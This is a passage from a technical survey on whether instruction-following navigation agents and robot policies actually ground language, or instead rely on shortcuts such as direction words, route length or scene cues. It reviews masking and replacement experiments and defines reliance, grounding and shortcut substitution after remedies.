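# Shortcut substitution after grounding interventions in instruction-following agents

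## Instruction-following agents and the remedies for ignored language

Instruction-following agents are programs that take a command in ordinary language, such as "turn left at the piano and stop at the third door", and carry it out in a simulated or physical environment. Some steer a virtual camera through photographs of houses or streets, and others control a robot arm. Most learn from demonstrations that pair an instruction with a correct route or movement.

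The example instruction contains several cues. "Left" is a direction word and can determine an action by itself. "Piano" is a landmark word, which is useful only once the agent has found the piano in the scene. "Third" is a count. The instruction's length, eleven words, is also a cue about when to stop, since longer instructions tend to go with longer routes. A person would probably look for the piano, but if the corridor has only one opening on the left, an agent can rely on "left" and reach the correct door without ever connecting the word "piano" with a piano.

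Researchers have proposed several remedies to make agents use instructions as their writers intended. Few experiments have tested what the agents rely on afterwards, and a remedied agent may have switched to another shortcut.

### The tasks and how researchers score them

Much of the indoor evidence comes from Room-to-Room (R2R). *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced this dataset, which is built from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. The panoramas form a graph, and the agent moves between neighbouring panoramas, a little over two metres apart. Crowdworkers wrote three instructions for each of about 7,200 routes. Every route is the shortest path between its ends and has four to six steps. This regularity lets an agent sometimes succeed without using the instructions. An agent that turns to a random heading and takes five steps forward succeeds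 on 16.3% of the validation routes in buildings outside the training set.

Room-across-Room (RxR) uses the same buildings, with instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) varied the length of its routes so that agents could not rely on a typical length, and 44.5% of the routes are not the shortest way to the goal. They warned that without such precautions an agent might score well while mostly ignoring the language.

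The two outdoor tasks, Touchdown and map2seq, share an environment of 29,641 Street View panoramas of Manhattan, but their instructions were collected differently. In *Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018), workers followed the route in the panoramas and described it as they went. They could not mention street names, shop names or other text in the images, so they wrote about traffic lights, flags and the colour of buildings. The map2seq writers saw only a map marked with shops, parks and churches. Schumann and Riezler collected these texts in *Generating Landmark Navigation Instructions from Maps as a Graph-to-Text Problem* (2020) to train a generator of directions, and had other workers check them by following the routes in Street View. They turned the collection into a navigation task in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022).

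| Task | Place | Instructions | Mean length (tokens) | Mean route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | indoor | 21,567 | 29 | 5 steps |
| RxR | indoor | 126,069 | 78 | 8 steps |
| Touchdown | Manhattan | 9,326 | 90 | 35 panoramas |
| map2seq | Manhattan | 7,672 | 55 | 40 panoramas |

The mix of cues also differs from task to task. In their 2020 paper, Schumann and Riezler tabulated the cues in samples of 25 instructions each from R2R, Touchdown and map2seq. Every instruction referred to at least one particular object or place, and nearly all included direction words (22, 24 and 25 instructions, respectively). Counts appeared in only 4 of the R2R instructions, compared with 9 for Touchdown and 11 for map2seq. An agent that cannot count is therefore at less of a disadvantage on R2R, which is set indoors, than on the two street-navigation tasks.

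The usual measure for indoor tasks is success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent stops within three metres of the goal. For outdoor tasks it is task completion, the share in which the agent stops at the goal panorama or one directly next to it. In both cases the agent must decide for itself when to stop. Both measures depend only on where the agent stops, so an agent that turned left at the piano as instructed scores the same as one that took the only available left turn.

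*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the main source here for robot arms. It presents a simulated benchmark of 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The robot succeeds if a stated goal condition holds at the end, such as the bowl being in the drawer. Three of the suites have ten tasks each, and each suite isolates one kind of variation. In the Spatial suite, the robot has to pick the right one of two identical bowls by its position. In the Object suite, each task involves a different object. The Goal suite keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes only what the robot should do with them. The remaining 100 tasks mix these kinds of variation, and ten of them, the Long suite, require longer sequences of movement.

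### Three kinds of agent

A sequential agent chooses each action based on what it sees now and has seen so far. The first R2R agent, by Anderson and colleagues, is a simple example. One recurrent network reads the instruction word by word. A second takes in the current image and the previous action, weights the words by their current relevance, and outputs probabilities for six actions (left, right, up, down, forward and stop).

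The agent's designers trained it in two ways. Under teacher forcing, the agent takes the correct action at every training step, regardless of what it predicted, so it never leaves the correct route. Under student forcing, it takes actions sampled from its own predictions, which can lead it off the route, and it learns to reach the goal from wherever it ends up.

A path-ranking agent scores complete candidate paths against the whole instruction and picks the best. *VLN-BERT* is an agent of this kind, and *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (2020) describes its set-up on R2R. A sequential agent first proposes up to 30 paths per instruction by beam search, which keeps the most promising partial routes at every step and extends them. More than 99% of the resulting sets contain a path that reaches the goal. The remaining task is to match the instruction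 to a path, and the path-ranking agent can compare "piano" with everything along a route, including things that a sequential agent would see only after turning.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies, which map what a robot observes to its next movement. Designers start with a vision-language model trained on large collections of images and text, then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. The resulting model takes in camera images and an instruction, and an action module turns its internal state into motor commands. Designers hope that the model's knowledge of what a carrot or a towel looks like will carry over to controlling the robot's arm.

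### Success with an input missing

Early papers often compared a new agent with random behaviour. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2019) argued in *Shifting the Baseline* that such comparisons miss dataset biases, and recommended a harder baseline, the same agent with one kind of input removed. They replaced the images or the instruction with zeros and retrained the same architecture. On R2R, in unseen buildings and with teacher forcing, the full agent succeeded in 19.6% of episodes. The success rate rose to 22.1% without vision and fell to 16.6% without language. An agent with neither, which received only its previous action and the currently possible moves, reached 17.1%.

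Student forcing restored the expected order, with 21.8% for the full agent, 13.9% without vision and 13.3% without language, so this R2R finding depends on how the agent was trained. It also concerns unused images. The same paper's clearer case of unused language is Embodied Question Answering, where an agent must walk to the object a question is about. Agents that never received the question ended an average of 4.11 metres from the target, compared with 4.17 metres for full agents. For a landmark word, ignoring the image and ignoring the language have the same effect, because an agent needs both the word and the sight of the object to connect them.

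Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, ran the vision test on two stronger sequential agents, again in unseen R2R buildings. The agents without images still had the instruction and the route structure (the directions they could move in from each point).

| Agent and training | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 35.2% | 29.0% |
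| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 39.7% | 40.5% |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 32.2% | 32.8% |

Route structure alone beat route structure plus images for one of the two agents, and came within a point of it for the other. In the training buildings, images helped both agents a great deal (62.8% with images against 36.1% without, for Self-Monitoring with student forcing). This suggests overfitting, since an agent trained on only 61 buildings can learn what one staircase looks like and fail to recognise the next. *Are You Looking?* also explains why removing vision lowers performance so little. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch and the graph allows a left turn in only one place, the agent can follow it without seeing the couch.

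These older results come from small recurrent networks, and scores have risen considerably since. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best published success rate on R2R in December 2021 was 78%, compared with 86% for people. The corresponding figures for Touchdown were 17% and 92%.

The problem has returned in robot policies, where language is now the input the policy can do without. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a current vision-language-action (VLA) model on images alone and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials (44.7% in the paper's results table), compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions.

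Their explanation starts from how people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so a closed cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet". Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The information that instruction and action share once the image is known cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that the image leaves open:

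I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the scene reveals the task, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, and an agent trained by ordinary imitation gains almost nothing from reading the instruction.

LIBERO can test whether a policy infers the task from the scene, because in its Goal suite the scene does not identify the task. Without instructions, the policy still reached 90.2% on the Spatial suite, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long. Lian and colleagues report that each scene in these three suites belongs to one task. On Goal, the policy's score fell to 9.8%, about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

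The pilot shows that a policy can do well on these benchmarks without language. It is weaker evidence for Lian and colleagues' interpretation, that a policy given instructions ignores them. The ordinary policy scored 97.4% on Goal, which it could not have done without using the instruction in some way. Its use of the instruction may still be shallow. When Liu and colleagues tested earlier policies on LIBERO, encodings of the full task descriptions worked no better than encodings of task identifiers, which suggests that a policy can use a sentence as little more than a label.

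A third experiment in the pilot used more varied, real-world recordings. The vision-only policy's training error was 0.13, compared with 0.08 with language. Lian and colleagues call the two comparable, although the first is more than 50% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the vision-only policy almost never succeeded, while the paper's ordinary baseline reached 55.2%, so instructions evidently helped considerably there.

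### Three families of remedy

One remedy changes the training examples by adding negatives, which are deliberately mismatched pairs of instruction and path that the model learns to reject. A negative is usually made by altering one side of a correct pair. For the instruction about the piano, one could keep the words and substitute a route that turns right, or keep the route and replace "piano" with "fireplace". Training then pushes the true pair's score above the false one's. This method suits path-ranking agents because they already produce a single score for an instruction and a complete path.

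Auxiliary losses change what the model has to predict from the training examples without changing the examples themselves. A loss is the quantity that training minimizes. For a navigation agent, the main loss measures how far its chosen actions depart from the correct ones. An auxiliary loss adds a second task, such as filling in hidden words in the instruction or estimating how much of the route the agent has completed. The original Self-Monitoring agent includes a progress monitor that makes this route estimate (the version in the comparison above left it out). AuxRN, another indoor agent, also trains on auxiliary tasks. The reasoning is that the main and auxiliary tasks use the same internal representation, so whatever the model learns about the instruction for one should be available to the other.

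Debiasing targets the link between scene and task that makes the instruction redundant. One way is to train on counterfactual data, in which the same scene appears with different instructions and correspondingly different actions, so the image alone no longer determines the action. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting such ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution, but note that recollecting existing data at scale is expensive. Their method keeps the old data and changes the training objective. The model estimates how likely an action is given the image alone, p(a | v), and given both the image and the instruction, π(a | v, ℓ), and the objective rewards a large value of log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]. That ratio grows when the instruction makes an action more likely than the scene already did. Guidance at inference applies a similar contrast after training. The policy computes its action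 with and without the instruction, and the final action exaggerates the difference, which strengthens whatever influence the instruction already had.

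## What grounding, reliance and shortcut substitution mean

Whether guidance at inference helps depends on what the agent was already responding to, which is seldom clear from its success rate. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures equally well by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout would not show which rule it had learned. When the shapes appeared in other places, its performance dropped to chance, so it had learned location.

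In their definition, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on systematically different data. The intended rule works on both, although they concede that which rule is intended depends on the observer. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines shortcuts relative to the task. Each task has a set of relevant input features, and a correlation between any other feature and the correct output is spurious. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. For example, water in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to tell land birds from water birds by their characteristics, but a relevant one if the task is to judge by habitat.

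The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. The link between instruction length and distance would probably remain in a much larger dataset, but R2R's routes are four to six steps long because of how its designers chose them.

### Reliance

Reliance on a cue is the performance an agent loses when someone alters that cue, minus the loss from an equally large random alteration. Write S for success with the intact instruction, S_c for success with the cue altered, and S_r for success after the random alteration:

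reliance = (S − S_c) − (S − S_r) = S_r − S_c

Subtracting the loss from random masking removes the harm that any damage to the instruction would do. Zhu and colleagues masked either all the object words or, as a control, the same number of random words. For PREVALENT, an indoor agent, masking object words cut success on R2R by 20% and random masking cut it by 8%, so its reliance on object words was 12 points of relative loss. For ARC, an outdoor agent, the losses were 36% and 55%, which gives a reliance of −19 points. Random masking also removes some direction words, and masking only those cut ARC's success by 90%, so the negative value does not mean that ARC would do better without object words.

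The control should match the alteration in kind as well as in size. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested whether image classifiers relied on suspected shortcuts, such as the background, by comparing the effect of altering the shortcut with the effect of simple pixel edits. The test also flagged 10 of 30 placebos, which were edits of the same type as the shortcut alterations that should have made no difference, such as swapping one background for another of the same sort. Using placebos as the control eliminated these false alarms. For the word "piano", a comparable placebo would be replacing it with a synonym.

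Reliance can also be zero for a cue that the model uses. In another of Alavi's experiments, the images contained eight redundant shortcuts. Randomising one of them rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five training runs, but measuring changes in the classifier's underlying score revealed all eight.

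### Grounding

Coelho Mollo (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, warns that people often conflate different notions of grounding. The paper focuses on referential grounding, which connects a system's internal representations to the world. For research on instruction-following agents, a narrower, behavioural notion is enough: an agent grounds "piano" if the word affects its action by way of the piano in the scene. This definition leaves open whether the agent's representations have intrinsic meaning. Coelho Mollo also argues that multimodal input and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They are not sufficient for behavioural grounding either, since a robot with a camera may still act on the word alone.

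The action must depend jointly on the instruction and the scene. It must change when the instruction names a different object in the same scene, and also when the named object moves and the instruction stays the same. An agent that has memorised a place for every object name meets only the first condition, while one that always turns at the piano, whatever the instruction, meets only the second.

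Suppose a corridor has two junctions, with a piano at the first and a fireplace at the second. Let w be 0 if the instruction names the piano and 1 if it names the fireplace, and let s be 0 for this layout and 1 if the objects are swapped. The correct junction is the first when w = s and the second when w ≠ s. A rule that uses only w or only s is right in two of the four combinations. But if researchers test only the familiar layout, where s is always 0, a rule that uses only w can get a perfect score.

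Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, propose a criterion for the first condition: a valid change of instruction should reliably produce different behaviour in the same scene. They tested the VLA π0.5 on LIBERO-Object by asking for another visible, reachable object. It went for the newly named object in 13.0% of trials and for the original one in 86.5%. The policy was still sensitive to language, but barely to the object names. On the original task, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered its success from 98.2% to 64.9%, while replacing only the object names with random nouns lowered it to 96.6%.

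Some policies respond to the identifying word without using the object it names. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), training paired "red" with a downward movement, and the test put the red object at the top. GR00T-N1.6, another VLA, picked the correct object in 5% of trials for "red" and 5% for "blue", where chance was 50%. A fixed preference for one position would have produced one high score and one low. Two scores near zero suggest that each word triggered the movement paired with it in training, which the paper calls a lexical-kinematic shortcut.

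Tests of the second condition can mislead if the object's new place is already familiar to the policy. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another, and π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In two of the five tasks, however, the swap put the object where the policy had learned to reach for a different task. Excluding reaches to those places left 29.

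### Four imaginary agents

Four agents receive the instruction "Turn left at the piano" in the same corridor, which has openings on both sides at each junction. The first ignores language and repeats the route it learned for this corridor. The second follows only direction words and takes the first opening on the named side. The third has learned a movement for each noun, so "piano" triggers a left turn at the first junction and "fireplace" triggers a left turn at the second. The fourth is fully grounded, so it finds the named object and turns there in the named direction. With the original instruction and layout, all four turn left at the first junction.

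| Change | Ignores language | Direction words only | Noun-triggered movement | Fully grounded (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" becomes "right" | left at first | right at first | left at first | right at first |
| "piano" becomes "fireplace" | left at second is correct; goes left at first | left at first | left at second | left at second |
| piano and fireplace trade places | left at first | left at first | left at first | left at second |
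| a dozen uninformative words added | left at first | left at first | left at first | left at first |

Moving the piano identifies the grounded agent but does not distinguish the other three from one another. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with their robot policies. An arm that returned to the object's old place could have been following either the scene or the object's name, so they added a test in which they requested a different object and left the scene unchanged.

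The two word changes together distinguish all four agents. However, an agent that turns in the named direction at the place where it remembers the named object would pass both word tests. It would fail only when the piano is moved.

Padding does not distinguish between any of the four, because the correct action stays the same. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) use "decision invariance" for keeping the correct action and "decision sensitivity" for correctly changing it when the task changes. Both measures require correct decisions before and after the change, so a model gets no credit for repeating an error. All four language models they tested, none of them a robot policy, scored higher on invariance than on sensitivity. Padding is still a useful test for navigation agents, because an agent that judges distance by instruction length might walk on to the second junction.

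### Substitution and its look-alikes

Shortcut substitution means that, on the same tests before and after a remedy, reliance on the old shortcut cue falls, reliance on a new one rises, and grounding stays flat. The invented figures below are for a remedy meant to stop an agent from choosing its route by direction words alone. Reliance is in percentage points of success, and the last column gives the share of grounding tests that the agent passes.

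| Outcome | Success | Reliance on direction words | Reliance on length | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 50% | 30 | 5 | 20% |
| Substitution | 50% | 10 | 25 | 20% |
| Exposure of a cue already in use | 50% | 10 | 25 | 20% |
| Addition of a cue | 55% | 30 | 25 | 20% |
| Change in share only | 40% | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| General accuracy gain | 60% | 36 | 6 | 24% |

Exposure produces the same figures as substitution. In exposure, the agent was already using length, but the direction words usually outweighed it when length was misleading. Alavi's linear model shows how this happens. Suppose the intended feature and the direction cue each have a weight of 2, and the length cue has a weight of 3. If only length points the wrong way, the sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the decision is correct. Once a remedy removes the direction cue, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1 and the decision is wrong,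 although the weight on length has not changed.

The same pattern appeared in Alavi's bird photographs, where both the background and a watermark predicted the label. Training a classifier to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. To rule out exposure in a navigation agent, researchers would have to measure its reliance on length before the remedy, using instructions with the direction words masked. If that reliance is already 25 points, the remedy has only exposed it.

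Geirhos and colleagues describe a well-known case from hiring, in which Amazon built a résumé-screening tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other clues, such as the names of all-women colleges. This looks like substitution, but their account does not show how much the tool used college names while it still had the applicants' names.

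With addition, the old reliance stays at 30 points and the agent gains a second shortcut. This may make the agent more fragile, but the new shortcut has not replaced the old one. A change in share can look like a shift towards length even when reliance on length has fallen. In the table, reliance on length falls from 5 points to 4 after the remedy, but its share of the total rises from 14% (5 of 35) to 29% (4 of 14). Any measure whose shares always sum to one, such as attention weights, has this problem, because when one share falls, another must rise.

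A general gain comes from an improvement unrelated to which cues the agent uses, such as more accurate stopping. Reliance and grounding both rise because a higher success rate can fall further. Dividing each figure by the success rate gives 60%, 10% and 40% both before and after the remedy, so the agent's use of cues has not changed.

### When direction words are a shortcut

Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, write that an agent must ground objects in the visual scene and directional phrases in actions. The correct action for "left" depends on the agent's heading, so if someone turns the agent around, it should respond to the same word by taking the opposite opening.

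Schumann and Riezler found a case where this fails. In their Manhattan environment, an agent can face only along a street, so the software may rotate it automatically when it reaches a three-way junction. If the agent does not register the rotation, following an instruction to turn right can take it down the wrong street. On map2seq, giving the agent information about heading changes raised task completion in unseen areas from 23.6% to 30.3%. On Touchdown, it made almost no difference (14.8% without it, 14.9% with it).

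Whether using "left" counts as a shortcut also depends on how "spurious correlation" is defined. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two views. In one, every simple correlation between an input feature and the correct output is spurious, which would include "left". In the causal view, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. "Left" is not spurious in this sense, because changing it changes the correct route.

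The causal view suits instructions better, and Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, refine it with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct answer would change if a feature that is present were different.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding an absent feature would produce the answer in question.

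A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it. "Left" is like "not" when the route has several left turns, and padding is like the director's name. Joshi and colleagues argue that relying on a necessary feature is undesirable only when the model ignores other necessary features. By that argument, the direction-only agent in the corridor goes wrong because it ignores "piano", and stopping it from using "left" would make it perform worse. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with language models, removing a necessary feature from the internal representation significantly hurt performance.

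The opposite deficit also exists. Hahn and colleagues found that certain top-performing navigation models relied only on the nouns. A remedy that makes such a model also use direction words has repaired an omission, even if the model then relies somewhat less on nouns.

Necessary features are harder to test than irrelevant ones, because changing "left" should change the action. Researchers can instead keep "left" fixed and change something else, but the result then also depends on how well the model handles that change. Joshi and colleagues showed this with RoBERTa-large, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They used pairs that shared most of their words but where the second sentence did not follow from the first. The model got 93.6% right on pairs from the dataset it had trained on, but only 56.2% on a set that also required rarer linguistic knowledge,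 such as how the passive works. Similarly, an agent that fails after the piano moves may be following "left" alone, or it may not recognise the piano from a new angle.

Ignoring a landmark does no harm when only one left turn is possible. In a building where every corridor offers only one way to turn, even a fully grounded agent could show almost no reliance on landmark words. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that ignoring some evidence can be beneficial, as when an object recogniser ignores an object's position in the picture. A test of grounding needs at least two open routes and a landmark that determines which one is correct. Replacing "piano" with "fireplace" doesn't test grounding if the corridor has no fireplace, because the new instruction has no correct answer.

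## Masking and replacing words to see what an agent uses

Most navigation datasets consist of photographs, so researchers can't move the objects in a scene. To find out what an agent uses, they usually edit the instruction instead. Masking blanks out a word. Replacing substitutes a random word of the same class, and swapping substitutes a plausible but wrong one, such as "right" for "left".

| Edit | What the agent receives |
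|---|---|
| None | Turn left at the piano and stop at the third door |
| Object words masked | Turn left at the BLANK and stop at the third BLANK |
| Two random words masked (control) | Turn left BLANK the piano BLANK stop at the third door |
| Object words replaced | Turn left at the football and stop at the third boat |
| Direction word swapped | Turn right at the piano and stop at the third door |

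In the usual masking experiment, a trained agent attempts the same routes with the original instructions and again with every word of one class hidden. Its reliance on that class is the drop in performance from hiding those words, minus the drop from hiding the same number of random words. Each class needs its own random-word control because the classes differ in size. An average R2R instruction has about six object words and two direction words, so masking objects hides many more words than masking directions.

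Replacing a word removes information, as masking does, but also adds false information. An agent that ignores the meaning of "piano" should do equally badly with a blank and with "football", while an agent that looks for a football should do worse with "football" than with a blank. Comparing replacement with masking isolates the effect of the false word, but the random-word control is still needed to show that the original word mattered.

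Swaps also need a control that changes the same number of random words, since any odd word may disrupt an agent's behavior. Scoring is harder too, because if the goal stays where it was, an agent that follows the swapped-in "right" perfectly will end up in the wrong place. A large drop in score can therefore mean that the agent followed the changed instruction.

### Nine agents on three datasets

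Zhu and colleagues ran the masking test on nine agents, using R2R, the English part of RxR, and Touchdown. They used trained agents released by other researchers and masked words only during testing. A tagging program picked out the nouns, which served as object words. The direction words were "left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop".

VLN-Transformer, an outdoor agent built on a pretrained language model, completed 16.1% of the Touchdown routes with intact instructions. Masking the object words lowered that score by 6% in relative terms, and masking the same number of random words lowered it by 15%, so the agent's reliance on object words is 6 − 15 = −9 points. Masking the direction words lowered the score by 45%, compared with 8% for the random-word control, so its reliance on direction words is 45 − 8 = 37 points.

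The same subtraction for all nine agents gives the following figures. Losses are percentages of each agent's original score. Recurrent VLN-BERT is a sequential agent, unlike VLN-BERT, which ranks paths.

| Agent | Task | Objects: loss / control | Reliance on objects | Directions: loss / control | Reliance on directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | R2R | 36 / 31 | 5 | 23 / 11 | 12 |
| FAST | R2R | 38 / 26 | 12 | 23 / 12 | 11 |
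| Recurrent VLN-BERT | R2R | 21 / 8 | 13 | 15 / 4 | 11 |
| PREVALENT | R2R | 20 / 8 | 12 | 11 / 3 | 8 |
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | 48 / 35 | 13 | 39 / 14 | 25 |
| HAMT | RxR | 32 / 23 | 9 | 28 / 9 | 19 |
| RCONCAT | Touchdown | 34 / 44 | −10 | 73 / 22 | 51 |
| ARC | Touchdown | 36 / 55 | −19 | 90 / 23 | 67 |
| VLN-Transformer | Touchdown | 6 / 15 | −9 | 45 / 8 | 37 |

The indoor agents used both kinds of word, while the outdoor agents depended on direction words and neglected objects. The control is necessary because it can change which kind of word appears to matter more. EnvDrop's raw losses were larger for object words than for direction words (36% against 23%), but subtracting the control reverses the order.

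Even when an agent relies on object words and direction words to a similar degree, each direction word matters more because there are fewer of them. Recurrent VLN-BERT's 13 points for objects are spread over about six words per instruction, while its 11 points for directions are spread over about two.

As with ARC earlier, the negative values outdoors come partly from random blanks that hide direction words ("left" and "stop" in the paper's sample instruction). Blanking only words that are neither nouns nor direction words in the control would avoid this. The outdoor scores are also already low. VLN-Transformer's −9 points correspond to about 1.5 points of task completion, or about 20 routes out of 1,400, so the safe reading is that there was no reliance on objects, whatever the sign of the value.

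Zhu and colleagues suspect that the outdoor agents' image features were too weak for crowded streets. They attribute the stronger reliance on directions in RxR than in R2R to differences in the routes. An R2R agent can often do well by heading for a likely goal, but RxR's routes are winding, so an agent that ignores the turns will get lost.

Random blanks also affected agents built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, much less. In the control for object words, they lowered performance by only 8% for each of the two Transformer agents on R2R, compared with 31% and 26% for the other two agents. Many Transformer models learn to fill in hidden words during pretraining, so these agents may have inferred some of the missing nouns from the rest of the sentence. If so, masking understates how much they use those nouns when they are visible.

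### False names and hidden objects

On all three datasets, the Transformer-based agents did worse when each object word was replaced with a random noun than when it was replaced with a blank. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these agents can align object words with things in the scene. The result shows that which noun appears affects what the agents do. But the same result would occur if each noun merely triggered a movement learned in training, because a wrong noun would then trigger a wrong movement.

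Masking objects in the images tests grounding more directly. At every viewpoint, Zhu and colleagues painted over the objects mentioned in the instruction with the average colour of their surroundings. An agent that connects the word "piano" with the piano should perform about as badly without the object as without the word.

Hiding the mentioned objects hurt the indoor agents much less. Recurrent VLN-BERT lost 5% of its success when the objects were hidden in the images and 21% when their names were removed from the text. HAMT lost 23% and 32%. Hiding the same number of random objects in the images did nearly as much harm (3% for Recurrent VLN-BERT and 20% for HAMT), so the mentioned objects were hardly more important than any others. Across the six indoor agents, the difference from this control was only 2 to 5 points. With every mentioned object hidden, success stayed above 44% on R2R and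 above 32% on RxR.

This comparison probably overstates the gap. The word test hid every noun, and in one sample instruction these included "middle" and "room", which don't name things that can be painted over in an image. Still, the tests show that five of the six agents relied much less on seeing the named things than on having their names in the instruction.

The agents used visual input. Painting over all visible objects except walls, floors and ceilings, about 35 per viewpoint, cut success by 30–67%. Flipping some of the views left to right cut it by 30–59%. Zhu and colleagues take the flipping result as evidence that the agents understand directions, but flipping also moves every landmark to the other side, so an agent that steered by landmarks would do worse too.

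### Masking words in training as well

Schumann and Riezler repeated the word test on Touchdown, except that they masked the words during training as well as testing. They masked growing numbers of object words or direction words, and tested their agent, ORAR, in familiar streets and in a part of Manhattan outside the training area.

Object words again hardly mattered. Task completion stayed almost level as they disappeared, and Schumann and Riezler conclude that the model mostly ignored them. Losing direction words hurt considerably, but the agent still did far better than the near-zero results they cite from Zhu and colleagues. (That description fits ARC, which kept a tenth of its score. VLN-Transformer kept more than half.)

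They believe their agent learned to infer the missing directions from redundancies in the instruction and from the words around the blanks. For example, "Turn BLANK at the light" still tells the agent to turn, and at some junctions it can turn only one way.

Masking words only in testing measures what a trained agent uses. Masking them in training too gives the agent a chance to learn to do without them, so this measures how much information the agent cannot recover from anywhere else.

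The large loss in one experiment and the milder loss in the other are therefore compatible for direction words on Touchdown. The agents relied on these words, but the rest of the instruction carried some of the same information. The comparison is loose because ORAR was a stronger agent, and its experiment compared object words with direction words without a random-word control.

Masking or replacing object words lowers performance only slightly, but this does not show that the words are uninformative. Other words may carry the same information, or the agent may have been unable to extract it from the images. A further experiment favours the second explanation, because ORAR navigated better without images and so had little use for the names of landmarks. Schumann and Riezler gave it the correct first heading and stopping point, leaving it only to choose directions at junctions. In unseen streets,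 it completed 57.9% of the Touchdown test routes without images, and 52.4% or 45.7% with them, depending on the type of image features.

When the retrained agent lost one cue, it apparently compensated by relying on others, but nobody measured which words it used instead. A grounding intervention might accidentally cause the same substitution.

### Short commands at the end of a route

Whatever controls are used, the final score in a masking test may misstate how much the missing word mattered, because success depends on a chain of decisions and one early wrong turn can ruin the rest. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) raise this objection to the masking studies in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* and measure a single decision instead.

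They use RxR, which records where the annotator was when saying each part of the instruction, so they can cut a route and its instruction short at the same point. They then append a new command, such as "Turn right and walk forward". They force the agent along the correct path up to the cut, then record the probability it gives to each neighbouring position and to stopping. The baseline is the same route without the extra command.

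They also filter the routes. For a turning command, at least one neighbouring position must lie in the named direction and at least two must lie elsewhere. This excludes cases where the agent follows the command only because it has nowhere else to go.

HAMT followed turning commands well. "Left" raised the probability of going left by 38 percentage points, and "right" raised that of going right by 44. Commands to turn back and to one side had effects of 43 and 48 points. "Forward" and "backward" had effects of only 16 points each. HAMT tended to go forward anyway, so "forward" had less room to raise that probability, and it often responded to "backward" by going back to the left or right.

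"Walk towards the [object]" had a much weaker effect. The command raised the probability of heading towards the object by 6.9 points across 839 test cases, each with a visible object within three metres and a neighbouring position in roughly its direction. An artificial agent biased only towards going forward produced a similar spread of errors.

Some of those 6.9 points may not be a response to the object. Without a command, HAMT stopped about 65% of the time, because the shortened instruction seemed to be over. The object command lowered this to 37%, which raised the combined probability of the other actions by the same amount. Direction commands lowered it further, to about 19% on average, but for the four commands that involved left or right, the gain in the named direction (38 to 48 points) was similar to that average fall in stopping (about 46 points). Naming a different object in the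 same place would separate a response to the object from a general tendency to keep walking.

Room names also had a modest effect. When HAMT was instructed to walk towards a type of room that began at a neighbouring position, it moved away from that room less than it otherwise did, but it still moved away on average.

Yang and colleagues then scored three agents by the average probability, in percent, each gave to the correct actions. The agents appear in order of their overall performance on RxR.

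| Agent | Stop | Turn | Object | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.7 | 27.1 | 11.1 | 23.6 |
| EnvDrop with CLIP features | 66.8 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 26.8 |
| HAMT | 71.7 | 43.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

HAMT, the best of the three overall, was far better than the others at turning but no better at walking towards objects. RxR's measures do not separate these skills, so HAMT's higher overall score could easily be mistaken for better general understanding of the instructions. HAMT's masking results on RxR show a similar imbalance, with a reliance of 19 points on direction words and 9 on object words. The masking studies do not all agree, though. Hahn and colleagues found that some path-ranking agents neglected directions instead.

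### Tests by skill

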